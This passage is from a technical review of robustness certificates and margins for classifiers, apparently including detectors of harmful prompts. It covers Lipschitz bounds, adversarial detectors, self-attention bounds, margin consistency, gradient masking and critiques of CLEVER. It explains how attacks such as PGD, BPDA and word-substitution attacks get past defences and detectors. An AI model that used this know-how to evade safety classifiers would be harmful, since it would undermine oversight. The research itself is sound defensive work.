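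On a 16-layer network that reads house numbers, the same method certified a radius of 0.029 for more than half of the test images. Accuracy was 96.4%, compared with 98.3% for the ordinary network. Raising the median radius above 0.08 required changing the architecture and reduced accuracy to 86%. So training can control L, at least for image networks of this size, but accuracy falls quickly as the certified radius grows.

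### Encouraging a small L without enforcing it

Khan and colleagues tried an approach that needs less computation. For each training image, they added random noise to create a neighbour, then penalised the encoder if the two embeddings were further apart than L times the distance between the images. The target was L = 0.032. After training, they froze the encoder and compared three heads: a linear layer, a linear support vector machine (a head trained to maximise its margin) and a nearest-prototype classifier with one prototype per class.

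The best result was on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The attack was projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an image using the model's gradients while keeping every pixel within ε of its original value. At ε = 0.20, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the prototype classifier with the constrained encoder kept 52.9% accuracy. Every classifier with an unconstrained encoder had accuracy close to zero.

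This is an improvement against that attack, but it isn't a certificate. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that "the Lipschitz constraint is enforced by sampling rather than by construction". After training, 25% of the sampled pairs still violated the constraint on MNIST, as did 95% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They could reduce the violations by raising the penalty, but accuracy fell. On their third dataset, Imagenette, accuracy was 76% with the weakest penalty and 31% with the strongest, which still left 13% of pairs in violation.

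Sampled noise is also a poor way to find the largest stretch. The average stretch across the sampled MNIST pairs was 0.028, slightly below the target. A map that keeps one of the 784 pixel directions unchanged and discards the other 783 has about the same average stretch over random steps, √(2/π)/28, because those steps point mostly in the discarded directions. But its L is 1, because an attacker can step along the direction it keeps. Khan and colleagues' encoder may not resemble this map, but an average of 0.028 does not rule out an L thirty times the target.

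The attack also measures distance differently from Khan and colleagues' theorem, which uses straight-line distance. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.2 is a straight-line distance of 5.6. When they used an attack that minimises straight-line distance, it needed an average change of only 2.93 to flip the best classifier's label, still nearly double the 1.57 for the same head without the constraint. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.194 both with and without the constraint.

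Two other results suggest that r/L does not explain everything here. The support vector machine and the prototype classifier are both designed to produce large margins, and the theorem applies to them in the same way, but the support vector machine gained much less from the constrained encoder. The prototype head also beat both linear heads without any constraint on L. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller L tends to shrink the distances between embeddings, and therefore the margin. An encoder can meet a stricter limit on L partly by shrinking its whole embedding, which is the reverse of the rescaling example.

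### A known L and an estimated one

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, compares classifiers whose Lipschitz constant L is known with ordinary ones whose L must be estimated. Their detectors reject suspicious images instead of trying to label them correctly.

The r/L argument applies to the image that the classifier receives. If an attacker changed the label by moving the original image no more than ε, the received image is within ε of one with a different label, so its certified radius cannot exceed ε. If L is a valid bound, a detector that rejects every image with a logit margin of √2 × L × ε or less will therefore catch every successful attack that moves an image no more than ε. It will also reject every harmless image with a margin that small.

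Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a network whose architecture guarantees that L is 1. They then tested VGG16, an ordinary network, estimating L separately for each image. The VGG16 figures below are for the simpler of their two detectors, and the other detector gave similar figures.

| Budget ε | SortNet, known L: harmless images rejected | VGG16, estimated L: harmless images rejected | VGG16: successful attacks "certified" |
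|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | not reported | 15.3% | 63.2% |
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 29.5% | 76.4% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 92.7% | 82.6% |

With the known L, the guarantee covers all successful attacks within the budget. But at ε = 1.0, the detector rejects 95% of harmless images, so it is hardly usable. Zhang and colleagues write in their discussion that the fully certified detector rejects 35–41% at ε = 0.5, but in their results those are the figures for the detectors with estimated L, and the certified one rejects 58.5%.

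They also report that, at ε = 0.3, their certified detector rejects 31.5% of harmless images, while a simpler rule that rejects any image whose certified radius on SortNet is below ε rejects 59%. With the same L and the same constant, the two rules are the same inequality rearranged, so the gap probably comes from how each method calculates the radius and not from the new theorem.

On VGG16, both detectors rejected every successful attack in the main tests, and the abstract describes 62–82% of these attacks as "both rejected and formally certified". The simpler detector estimates L by running its own attack within ε on each incoming image and dividing the fall in the logit margin by the distance. But if we put this estimate into the detector's test, the distance and the estimate cancel, so the detector in effect rejects an image whenever its own attack changes the label.

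That may well be a useful detector. At ε = 0.5, an ordinary VGG16's prediction is easy to flip for nearly every CIFAR-10 image, so the detector rejects nearly all of them, which explains the false positives. After Zhang and colleagues trained VGG16 to resist attacks, the simpler detector's false-positive rate at the same ε fell to 29.8%.

The certified share is harder to interpret. An attack counts as certified if the estimate of L is at least as large as the value the proof requires, and that value depends on the original image. An operator who receives a suspicious image doesn't have the original, as experimenters do, and so can't tell whether the guarantee applies.

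The certified share also depends on the attack. Zhang and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that pushed each image as deep as possible into the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, both detectors still rejected every successful attack, but the certified share fell to between 3% and 31%. A more thorough estimate of L raised that share to between 68% and 99.5% but produced more false positives. A certificate, as the term is used here, holds for every perturbation in the set, so it cannot cover 76% of one set of attacks and 9% of another within the same budget. The adaptive attack also wasn't designed to mislead the detector's search, for example by looking for misclassified images from which a short gradient-based attack fails.

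### Why transformers make L hard to bound

The text encoders in the previous sections are transformers, and their main component, self-attention, has no finite L over all possible inputs. Each token's output is a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights come from multiplying token vectors together and passing the products through a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1.

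Suppose that three tokens have the one-dimensional embeddings 0, s and −s, and set all the learned weights to 1. The token at 0 has equal attention weights on all three, so its output is 0. If we increase its embedding by a small amount t, its attention weights shift towards s, and its output rises by about (1/3 + 2s²/3) × t. The output moves about as far as the input for s = 1, 67 times as far for s = 10, and nearly 6,700 times as far for s = 100. This ratio keeps growing with s, so no single L bounds it for every s.

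*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020), by Kim and colleagues, traces the problem to the token at zero, which gives equal weight to all other tokens however far away they are. Their alternative computes the weights from the distances between tokens, so distant tokens count for less. They prove that this version has a finite L if the layer uses the same matrix for the two vectors it compares, but can lack one otherwise. It changes the architecture, so it gives no bound for an encoder already trained with standard attention.

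The infinite L can be avoided for text. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that the set of possible inputs is finite, so the token vectors cannot be arbitrarily long. Self-attention has a finite L on a bounded set of inputs, but we still need to know how large it is.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) collects three bounds for a single attention layer. To compare them, we use an input of 100 tokens with a combined length of 10 and set the size of every learned matrix in the formulas to 1. These round numbers are for illustration and were not measured on a real encoder.

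- The bound from Hu and colleagues (2024) grows with the square of the number of tokens and comes to about 2 million.
- The bound from Castin and colleagues (2024) grows with the square root of the number of tokens and comes to about 3,500.
- The bound from Yudin and colleagues (2025) depends on how the layer distributes its attention. It comes to 3 if every token attends equally to all 100, and to just over 100 if every token splits its attention between the same two.

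The last bound is much smaller because it uses the attention weights at a single input. A certificate requires the largest value over every input the attacker could reach, and the attention weights can change from one input to another.

These figures are for one layer, and an encoder stacks many. Each layer normally adds its output to its input, which raises its bound by 1, and the bounds of successive layers multiply. Over twelve layers, Yudin and colleagues' most favourable value of 3 gives 4¹², or about 17 million, and Castin and colleagues' 3,500 gives around 10⁴². Both results leave out the rest of the network and assume that the vectors stay in the same range from layer to layer.

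Suppose an embedding is 12.5 from the boundary, half the distance between the clusters in Mashaido and Das's data. Dividing 12.5 by 17 million gives a certified radius of less than a millionth in the space of token embeddings. If token vectors have length 1, this radius would cover replacing one word with another only if their embeddings were practically identical.

Zhang and colleagues avoid such products by estimating L near each image. On ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images, one of their detectors caught every successful attack in the test at ε = 0.1 while rejecting 3.6% of harmless images. It counted 63% of the attacks as certified, but the estimate of L has the same weakness as on VGG16.

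The 17 million is only an upper bound on how much the encoder can stretch distances. Tsuzuku and colleagues' bound was about 40 times too large for a small image network, and multiplying over more layers usually increases the excess. The encoder may therefore be far more stable than the certificate suggests, but we can't establish that from either the bound or the 12.5.

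## Can a margin show which inputs are fragile without proving anything?

A margin that can't certify a prediction might still show which predictions are easiest to overturn. An operator could then send the most fragile inputs to a human reviewer or a slower filter. This only requires the margin to rank one classifier's inputs correctly by fragility. Showing that one classifier is more robust than another also requires their margins to be on the same scale, and guaranteeing a single prediction requires even more.

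### When a threshold finds the fragile inputs

The best evidence for ranking by margin comes from Ngnawé and colleagues, whose formula for the boundary distance appeared in the first section. They call a classifier margin-consistent if the input margin and the logit margin put any two inputs in the same order. Writing d_in for the input margin and d_out for the logit margin, this means that for all inputs x₁ and x₂,

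d_in(x₁) ≤ d_in(x₂) if and only if d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂).

An input is fragile if a change of size ε or less can flip its label. Ngnawé and colleagues prove that a classifier is margin-consistent if and only if, for every ε, some logit-margin threshold perfectly separates fragile inputs from robust ones. The threshold is the logit margin of the fragile input with the largest input margin. In a margin-consistent classifier, all other fragile inputs have logit margins no higher than this, and all robust inputs have higher ones. If the logit margin and input margin rank two inputs in opposite orders, some ε makes one fragile and the other robust, and any threshold that flags the fragile one also flags the robust one.

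In the toy example, a logit margin threshold of 5 separates the fragile inputs from the others. The three attacks have margins of 4.2 or less and flip after one replacement, while the three benign texts have margins of 9.8 or more and flip only after two.

Yet the toy classifier is not margin-consistent by the definition above. All three attacks have an input margin of one word, so the definition requires them to have equal logit margins, which they don't. The "necessary" half of the theorem therefore fails when input margins tie, a case missing from the proof. Ties are rare when the input margin is a pixel distance but common when it is a number of words. A threshold requires only the weaker condition that an input with a larger input margin always has a larger logit margin.

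A Lipschitz encoder doesn't guarantee that inputs with smaller logit margins are more fragile. Suppose the logit margin can change by at most 1 per unit of change in the input. One input is 1 unit from the boundary and has a logit margin of 0.9, and another is 5 units away and has a logit margin of 0.5. Their certified radii, 0.9 and 0.5, are both valid, but ranking them by logit margin makes the more robust input appear more fragile. This can happen because the bound prevents an input close to the boundary from having a large logit margin but allows a distant input to have a small one.

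Margin consistency doesn't imply robustness either. A classifier could rank its inputs perfectly even if a tiny change could flip every one of them.

### Rankings on 32 image classifiers

Ngnawé and colleagues measured margin consistency on classifiers trained to resist attacks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs with 100 classes. For each of the 10,000 test images, they estimated the input margin with FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label. They measured the size of a change by the largest difference in any pixel value.

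They then compared the two orderings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of images is in the same order and 0 if as many pairs agree as disagree. Thirty of the 32 models had a τ between 0.68 and 0.85 (the paper's text gives a maximum of 0.86). Ignoring ties, the logit margin therefore put 84% to 92% of pairs in the right order. On the 26 models for which they also tried the exact boundary distance, τ changed by at most 0.04.

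The table also shows how well a threshold worked at ε = 8/255, a standard attack size for these datasets.

| Model | Score | Kendall's τ | Robust images flagged when catching 95% of fragile ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 models | Logit margin | 0.68–0.85 | 12–33% |
| Model from Ding and colleagues (2020) | Logit margin | 0.28 | 83% |
| Same model | Learned pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 51% |
| Model from Xu and colleagues (2023) | Logit margin | 0.43 | 83% |
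| Same model | Learned pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 33% |

The two exceptions aren't unusually weak models. Xu and colleagues' model kept 64% accuracy under attack, more than all but two of the other CIFAR-10 models. Both exceptions were trained with methods designed to increase the input margin directly. This may have changed how the input margin relates to the logit margin, but two models are too few to tell.

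Ngnawé and colleagues partly corrected the ranking for these models by training a small network to predict the input margin from the embedding. They used 5,000 training images, with FAB's estimates as targets, and called the network's output a pseudo-margin. The improvement shows that the embeddings contained information about fragility that the logit margin did not capture. Even so, both pseudo-margins ranked images less accurately than the logit margin did on the other 30 models.

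These results depend on the models already being robust. At ε = 8/255, their accuracy under attack ranged from 19% to 68%, so each model was fragile on many images and robust on many others. An ordinary image classifier is usually fragile on nearly every image at this ε, so a threshold would have few robust images to separate from the fragile ones. Ngnawé and colleagues did not test ordinary classifiers or text.

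The input margins are also estimated with an attack, so they are upper bounds. Ngnawé and colleagues compared the share of images that were classified correctly and found robust using FAB with the accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The figures differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100. This agreement makes large errors at that ε less likely, but both figures depend on attacks succeeding. If FAB overestimated the input margin most for images with large logit margins, τ would be too high.

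### Why the ranking works, and when it might stop

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the encoder stretches distances towards the boundary by roughly the same factor for every input. Ranking inputs by margin requires this factor to be similar across inputs, even if it is large, while a Lipschitz constant limits its largest value.

The closest thing to a later test we know of is *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), which covers 84 runs of image classifiers. How far a perturbation moved an image's logits was almost unrelated to the image's margin (the rank correlation was −0.02 for convolutional networks), so images with small margins accounted for most of the label flips. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because the paper measures whether particular perturbations flipped labels rather than the smallest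 change that could flip them.

Very long training could weaken the ranking. Ngnawé and colleagues point to neural collapse, in which all embeddings of a class shrink towards a single point, so their distances to the boundary become nearly equal. In practice the collapse is incomplete, and the remaining differences may still be informative. Tight, widely separated clusters usually give a large Δ, so a classifier can score very well on Δ even though its margins are little help in identifying fragile inputs. Clean texts form such a cluster in Mashaido and Das's DistilBERT detector, so most of them probably have similar boundary distances, and a ranking would depend on small differences.

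### Does the ranking carry over to text?

Raina and Gales (2023) tested a similar idea on ordinary text classifiers in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*. They used TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms, to estimate the smallest change that flips each text's label. They measured changes by cosine distance in general-purpose embeddings, and called a text attackable if a change smaller than 0.15 flipped its label.

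They then tried to predict which texts were attackable for a classifier called Electra. On movie reviews labelled positive or negative, Electra's own confidence achieved an F1 of only 0.244, while a detector trained on the embeddings of three other classifiers reached 0.461. With two classes, confidence is an increasing function of the logit margin, so both rank these reviews in the same order.

The logit margin may have had almost no value here. Raina and Gales also tried the average confidence of the three other models, which gave an F1 of 0.243. On a second dataset, made up of tweets, both versions of confidence scored 0.457. The scores would agree this closely if the best threshold in each case flagged every text, because F1 would then depend only on how many texts are attackable.

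This result doesn't rule out margin consistency for text. Electra had no adversarial training, and TextFooler, with its default settings, flipped Electra's predictions on 76% of the test reviews it had classified correctly. The failure could be due to the lack of adversarial training, the nature of text, or both.

With text, the order of inputs by fragility also depends on the attack, a problem that better training would not solve. Raina and Gales ranked texts by the smallest successful change under TextFooler and under BAE, which uses a language model to suggest replacements. Across three models and two datasets, the rank correlation between the two orderings was never above 0.17. The detector trained on TextFooler results also lost its advantage over confidence when they used it to find texts that were easy for BAE to attack. The two attacks allow different replacements, so a text's input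 margin can be small under one and large under the other.

We know of no study that correlates the minimum class distance Δ with attack success on text classifiers, though one may exist. Such a study would have to compare many classifiers, because Δ cannot rank individual texts.

### Adjusting the margin for paraphrases

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, address the problem that two texts can have the same margin but differ in how far a paraphrase can move them. Their attacker may use any paraphrase that stays within a distance η of the original in the embedding space of a separate "proxy" model, which stands in for a judge of meaning. For a linear head on any embedding, they define

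adjusted margin = ordinary margin − η × s(x),

where s(x) is the most that the classifier's score can change per unit of proxy distance near the text x. The ordinary margin here is negative if the classifier has the label wrong.

Suppose two correctly classified texts both have a margin of 4, and η is 0.5. If s(x) is 2 for the first text, its adjusted margin is 4 − 1 = 3. If s(x) is 10 for the second, its adjusted margin is 4 − 5 = −1, so a permitted paraphrase should be able to change its predicted class.

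To calculate s(x), Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari treat the text as if it could vary continuously and measure how fast small variations move both embeddings. With J and P for the matrices of these derivatives for the classifier and the proxy, and w for the head's weights,

s(x)² = wᵀ J (PᵀP)⁻¹ Jᵀ w.

The generalised eigenvalue in their title, λ*, is the largest value this expression can take for any w of length 1. Using √λ* in place of s(x) never understates the predicted movement, but it tends to overstate it because paraphrases often move an embedding in directions that don't affect the head's output. In their experiments, √λ* was typically 5 to 11 times s(x).

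The adjusted margin applies the r/L idea with a separate stretch factor for each text. But the derivatives describe only very small changes to a continuous version of the text, so a positive adjusted margin doesn't prove anything about actual paraphrases.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the ratio of the margin to s(x). This ratio is the smallest η at which the approximation predicts a flip. They used FinBERT, which classifies financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral, and generated a median of 35 usable paraphrases per sentence. Across 184 sentences that flipped, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the smallest proxy distance at which a paraphrase changed the label. The ratio predicted whether a sentence would flip within a typical paraphrase distance with an AUC of 0.91. They call it a "ranking index".

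Some of this agreement is built in, because Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculated s(x) from the same paraphrases that supplied the flips. If a paraphrase at a proxy distance of 0.3 crosses the boundary, s(x) must be at least the margin divided by 0.3, so the ratio is at most 0.3. This bound ignores a small correction in their calculation and can fail when the flip is to a class other than the closest competitor. A sentence flipped by a close paraphrase is therefore almost certain to get a low ratio. A fairer test would calculate s(x) from one set of paraphrases and look for flips in another. They also don't report how well the ordinary margin predicts flips, so it is unclear whether the adjustment helps.

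### Comparing models and guaranteeing predictions

Margins aren't comparable between models, even when they rank inputs well within each model. To catch 95% of fragile CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, Ngnawé and colleagues needed a logit-margin threshold of 1.20 for one model and 11.04 for another. An image with a logit margin of 5 would count as robust on the first model and fragile on the second. The second model was less robust, with 37% accuracy under attack compared with 51% for the first.

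Margins can still reduce the computation needed to compare models' robustness. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked only 500 images per model, used the results to choose a margin threshold for that model, and counted how many of the 10,000 test images it classified correctly with a margin above that threshold. This method estimated accuracy under attack well for the strongly margin-consistent models, but not for the two exceptions.

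The comparison is then only as reliable as the attack it uses. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), adversarial training of a text-retrieval model seemed to reduce attack success much more when the attack searched for up to 128 steps than when it searched more broadly for up to 512.

Ranking errors are tolerable when the margin is used only to choose which inputs to work on. For example, *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the logit margin as a common score for choosing which training examples to attack, where a poor choice wastes computation. The same errors are more serious in a filter that accepts every input with a large margin, because it could accept an attack.

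Guaranteeing that a prediction won't change requires a limit on how far an attacker can move the class scores. *FragileFlow* (2026) proves that if no class score can move by more than ε, the logit margin can fall by at most 2ε. A prediction with a logit margin of 5 therefore can't change if every score provably moves by less than 2.5, but ranking inputs by margin doesn't establish such a limit.

Perfect margin consistency would come close to providing a certificate. If someone certified a single image at some ε, every image with a larger logit margin would also be robust at that ε. But this requires a proof that logit margins rank all inputs in order of robustness, and even the best τ of 0.85 leaves about one pair in 13 in the wrong order. An attacker can look for inputs that the margin ranks wrongly.

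A statistical guarantee is easier to get. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* includes a "no-flip certificate" that limits the probability that an image is certified but still flips. With the limit set at 5%, the method certified 23% of images, and 0.02% of all images were certified but flipped. The 5% limit is much looser, since it would allow about a fifth of the certified images to flip. It also holds only on average, over images similar to those used to set the threshold, so it does not cover inputs an attacker has chosen because they are fragile despite a large margin.

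## Can gradient masking make a margin look larger than it is?

Ngnawé and colleagues used an attack to estimate each image's input margin. The estimate is too large whenever the attack misses a smaller change that would also fool the model. Most attacks on images follow the model's gradients. Under gradient masking, adversarial inputs exist but the gradients don't lead to them. Masking can therefore inflate an estimated input margin, the minimum class distance Δ and an estimated radius.

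### How gradients mislead an attack

An attacker can use the gradient to find how fast the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, rises as each input value increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates the gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack Khan and colleagues used, repeats this in smaller steps. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe three ways a defence can make these gradients useless.

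Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because part of the defence changes in jumps. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Under the developers' own attack, the model was still 50% accurate on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% with their method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which uses the real encoding to classify an image but a smooth approximation of it to calculate gradients.

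Stochastic gradients come from randomised defences. One defence switches off a random selection of neurons each time it runs, so a gradient calculated for one selection may be wrong for the next. An attack that averaged the gradient over ten selections at every step again reduced accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031. The general method, Expectation over Transformation, averages over whatever the defence randomises.

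Vanishing and exploding gradients arise in very long computations, where the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean each image before classification, has this problem. BPDA reduced its accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%. An attacker can also use reparameterisation, which limits the search to images that the cleaning step would leave unchanged.

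Athalye and colleagues examined nine uncertified defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that were said to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for masking that follows from a defence's design. Their new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially, succeeding against it on 45% of images. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the claims made for them held up, with 47% and 15% accuracy under attack.

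### Missing attacks and overconfident classifiers

Δ is too large if the sample lacks the attacks closest to benign texts. Suppose that, in the toy example, the classifier labels a harmful text with the embedding (3, 1) as benign. With this text in the sample, Δ is 2. If gradient masking keeps the researcher's attack search from finding the text, Δ stays at 5. A sample made without attacking the classifier, such as Mashaido and Das's, can lack such texts even without masking.

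Training a classifier to separate the classes can cause masking. With two classes and a logit margin of m, the gradient of the usual training loss equals, apart from its sign, the gradient of the margin multiplied by 1/(1 + eᵐ). This factor is 0.7% for a margin of 5 and about two billionths for a margin of 20. PGD uses only the sign of each number in the gradient, so a small gradient alone doesn't stop it. But at a margin of around 100, the factor is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, even if the boundary is close.

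*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes unintended gradient masking in classifiers that read marks on ballot papers. After ordinary training, two of the networks often gave one class a probability of exactly 1, and their gradients were zero because of rounding. Changing the attack's loss function solved the problem.

Masking also affects text classifiers. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) divided the logits of a movie-review classifier by a small constant. This enlarges every logit margin without moving the decision boundary, so every adversarial text that worked before still works. Yet accuracy rose from 20% to 59% under PWWS, an attack that replaces words, and from 18% to 54% under TextFooler. Both attacks use the classifier's probabilities to choose replacements, and these probabilities now barely changed with each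 replacement because the classifier's average confidence was 99.98%.

Raina and colleagues found that most of the apparent gain disappeared when they recalibrated the classifier before attacking it. They also produced the effect by normalising the gradients during otherwise standard training, which raised accuracy under the PWWS attack to 53%. We don't know whether the wide gaps between clusters in Mashaido and Das's work have a similar effect.

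### Estimating L from gradients

Masked gradients can also make an estimate of the Lipschitz constant L too small, which makes the radius r/L too large. Bounds calculated from a network's weights, like those of Tsuzuku and colleagues, don't rely on gradients at particular inputs, but they are often so loose that estimating L from sampled gradients is attractive.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER that estimates L by sampling. For one image and one rival class, it works as follows:

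1. Choose random points within a distance R of the image, in 500 batches of 1,024.
2. At each point, calculate the gradient of the logit margin between the predicted class and the rival. Keep the length of the longest gradient in each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a curve with a finite upper limit, to the 500 values, and use that limit as L.
4. Divide the image's logit margin by L. If the result exceeds R, which was 5 in the experiments, report R instead.

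The score against an attacker who accepts any wrong label is the smallest result over all rival classes. The true L is the length of the longest gradient in the region, so an estimate taken from the longest gradient in a sample can only be too low. The fitted curve is meant to correct this underestimate.

When Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER scores with attacks on the network Inception-v3, the score was larger than an adversarial change the attack had already found on up to 25% of images. They point out that the differences were fairly small, and on two other large networks this happened on at most 4% of images. Still, the score is not a lower bound for the affected images, even though nobody had tried to mask the gradients.

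### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, shows that the error can be much larger. The counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary network:

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c,

where ceil rounds up to the next whole number and c is the number of steps per unit. With c = 255, h changes each pixel by less than 1/255, so the network behaves almost exactly as before. But the staircase is flat everywhere except at its jumps, and a random point almost never lands on a jump. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero.

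Suppose a classifier has one pixel x as input and a logit margin of 10 × (0.5 − x). At x = 0.3, the margin is 2 and the Lipschitz constant L is 10, so the radius is 0.2, which is also the exact input margin. If the staircase function is applied to x first, the input margin is still about 0.2, but CLEVER estimates L as zero and its score rises to the cap of 5, even though a pixel can only range from 0 to 1.

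CLEVER is only intended for functions with a finite L, and a staircase doesn't have one. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp that takes up a fraction δ of the step. Each ramp has a slope of 1/δ, so L is finite. If δ is one ten-millionth, the one-pixel classifier has an L of 100 million and a valid certified radius of 0.00000002. But there is a 95% chance that none of CLEVER's 512,000 points lands on a ramp, in which case the score is again 5. The input margin is about 0.2 throughout, so the certified radius is far too small and a score of 5 is 25 times too large.

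The ramps have to be extremely narrow to inflate the CLEVER score on a real image. Goodfellow's example uses ramps a fifth as wide as a step. In an image with 784 pixels, about 157 pixels would be on such ramps at any sampled point, and the slope for each would be five times as steep as without the staircase. If the pixels matter about equally, the sampled gradients would have larger norms than before, and the CLEVER score would be lower.

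Rounding can produce the same flatness without a staircase. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so every function it calculates is either constant or changes in jumps. Goodfellow gives the example of sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs. Their gradient can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and CLEVER does not detect this.

Goodfellow's general objection is that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". CLEVER's estimate of L can be too high or too low, and when it is too low, the reported radius may contain adversarial inputs. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) accepts this objection and describes CLEVER as having a "soundness problem". Luo and colleagues still include CLEVER in their 2026 review as a way to estimate L near an input.

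The staircase is an extreme case, and errors on ordinary networks are smaller. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) calculates L exactly for small networks and compares several estimates with it. The last column shows approximately how much each estimate's average error would change a radius, for networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s.

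| Method | Type of result | Error in L | Radius compared with the one from exact L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest sampled gradient | Lower bound on L | −42% | 1.7 times |
| CLEVER | Estimate | −37% | 1.6 times |
| FastLip | Upper bound on L | +63% | 0.6 times |
| Product of layer bounds | Upper bound on L | +213% | 0.3 times |

On networks trained on artificial data, CLEVER's estimate was 28% too high, so the direction of the error isn't predictable. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) found a smaller error, with CLEVER about 1% too low on average. But at one point in one network's training, CLEVER estimated L at 127, while its estimates at all other points were below 4. Only a method with guaranteed bounds could show that the 127 was wrong.

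No fast method can remove this uncertainty in general. Jordan and Dimakis prove, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm can guarantee an estimate of L within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size.

### The reply from CLEVER's developers

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives three answers to Goodfellow. CLEVER uses logits instead of probabilities, so an overconfident final layer doesn't flatten its gradients. It samples many points around the image, so some are likely to fall outside a small masked region. If a defence contains a layer without useful gradients, the user can use BPDA to calculate gradients as if the layer weren't there.

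One test of BPDA used DenseNet, a large image classifier, with two masking layers. One layer reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. With BPDA, the CLEVER scores were 19–28% lower than without the masking layers, so neither layer inflated the CLEVER score.

BPDA deals with a staircase that the user knows about. It requires the user to identify the layer that causes the masking and find a smooth replacement, but overconfidence and training against weak attacks spread masking through the whole network. Using logits doesn't help when units in earlier layers level off, and taking many samples doesn't help with the narrow ramps in the one-pixel example. Weng and colleagues say that CLEVER gives a reasonable score "unless backpropagation", the standard way to calculate gradients, "fails". Goodfellow's complaint was that users can't tell from CLEVER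 when that has happened.

The score with BPDA also measures only the robustness of the network without its masking layer, which Weng and colleagues call "intrinsic" robustness. Reducing a channel from 256 brightness values to 3 bits leaves 8 levels, so changing a pixel at the edge of a level by one value can shift the masking layer's output by 32. The complete classifier may therefore be easier to fool than the score indicates.

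Weng and colleagues also take the objection to be about black-box attacks, which estimate gradients by comparing outputs at nearby inputs. But the staircase's gradient is also zero under ordinary backpropagation. Even without these problems, CLEVER is still an estimate, as the Inception-v3 results show.

### Signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking and warn that the list may not cover every case. Each sign shows that an attack was weaker than it could have been, so the input margins estimated with that attack are too large.

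| Sign | What it shows | When masking goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack is probably stuck | The iterative attack does better but still misses many adversarial inputs |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The gradients are unhelpful | Both attacks fail |
| An attack with no size limit leaves some accuracy | The attack is failing, since it could replace the whole image | Only small changes are hard to find |
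| Random sampling succeeds where gradients fail | Adversarial inputs exist nearby | Adversarial inputs are too rare to find by chance |
| A larger ε doesn't raise the success rate | The attack isn't using its extra freedom | Success rises but remains too low |

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, argues that masking is likely if a one-step attack is much less effective than a strong one. Gomes compared the accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers under several attacks, including SPSA, a black-box attack, and AutoAttack, the strongest of them. The attacks in this table use ε = 8/255, except the one without a limit. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the changes made by FGSM and PGD, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

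| Classifier | No attack | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack | PGD, no limit | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended WideResNet-28 | 93% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.07 |
| Trained against FGSM (ε = 16/255) | 71% | 77% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0.07 |
| Trained against PGD (ε = 8/255) | 66% | 35% | 29.5% | 39% | 27.5% | 0% | 0.72 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5% | 76% | 73.5% | 73% | 39% | 4% | 0.45 |
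| Feature Scatter | 87% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67% | 39% | 0% | 0.48 |

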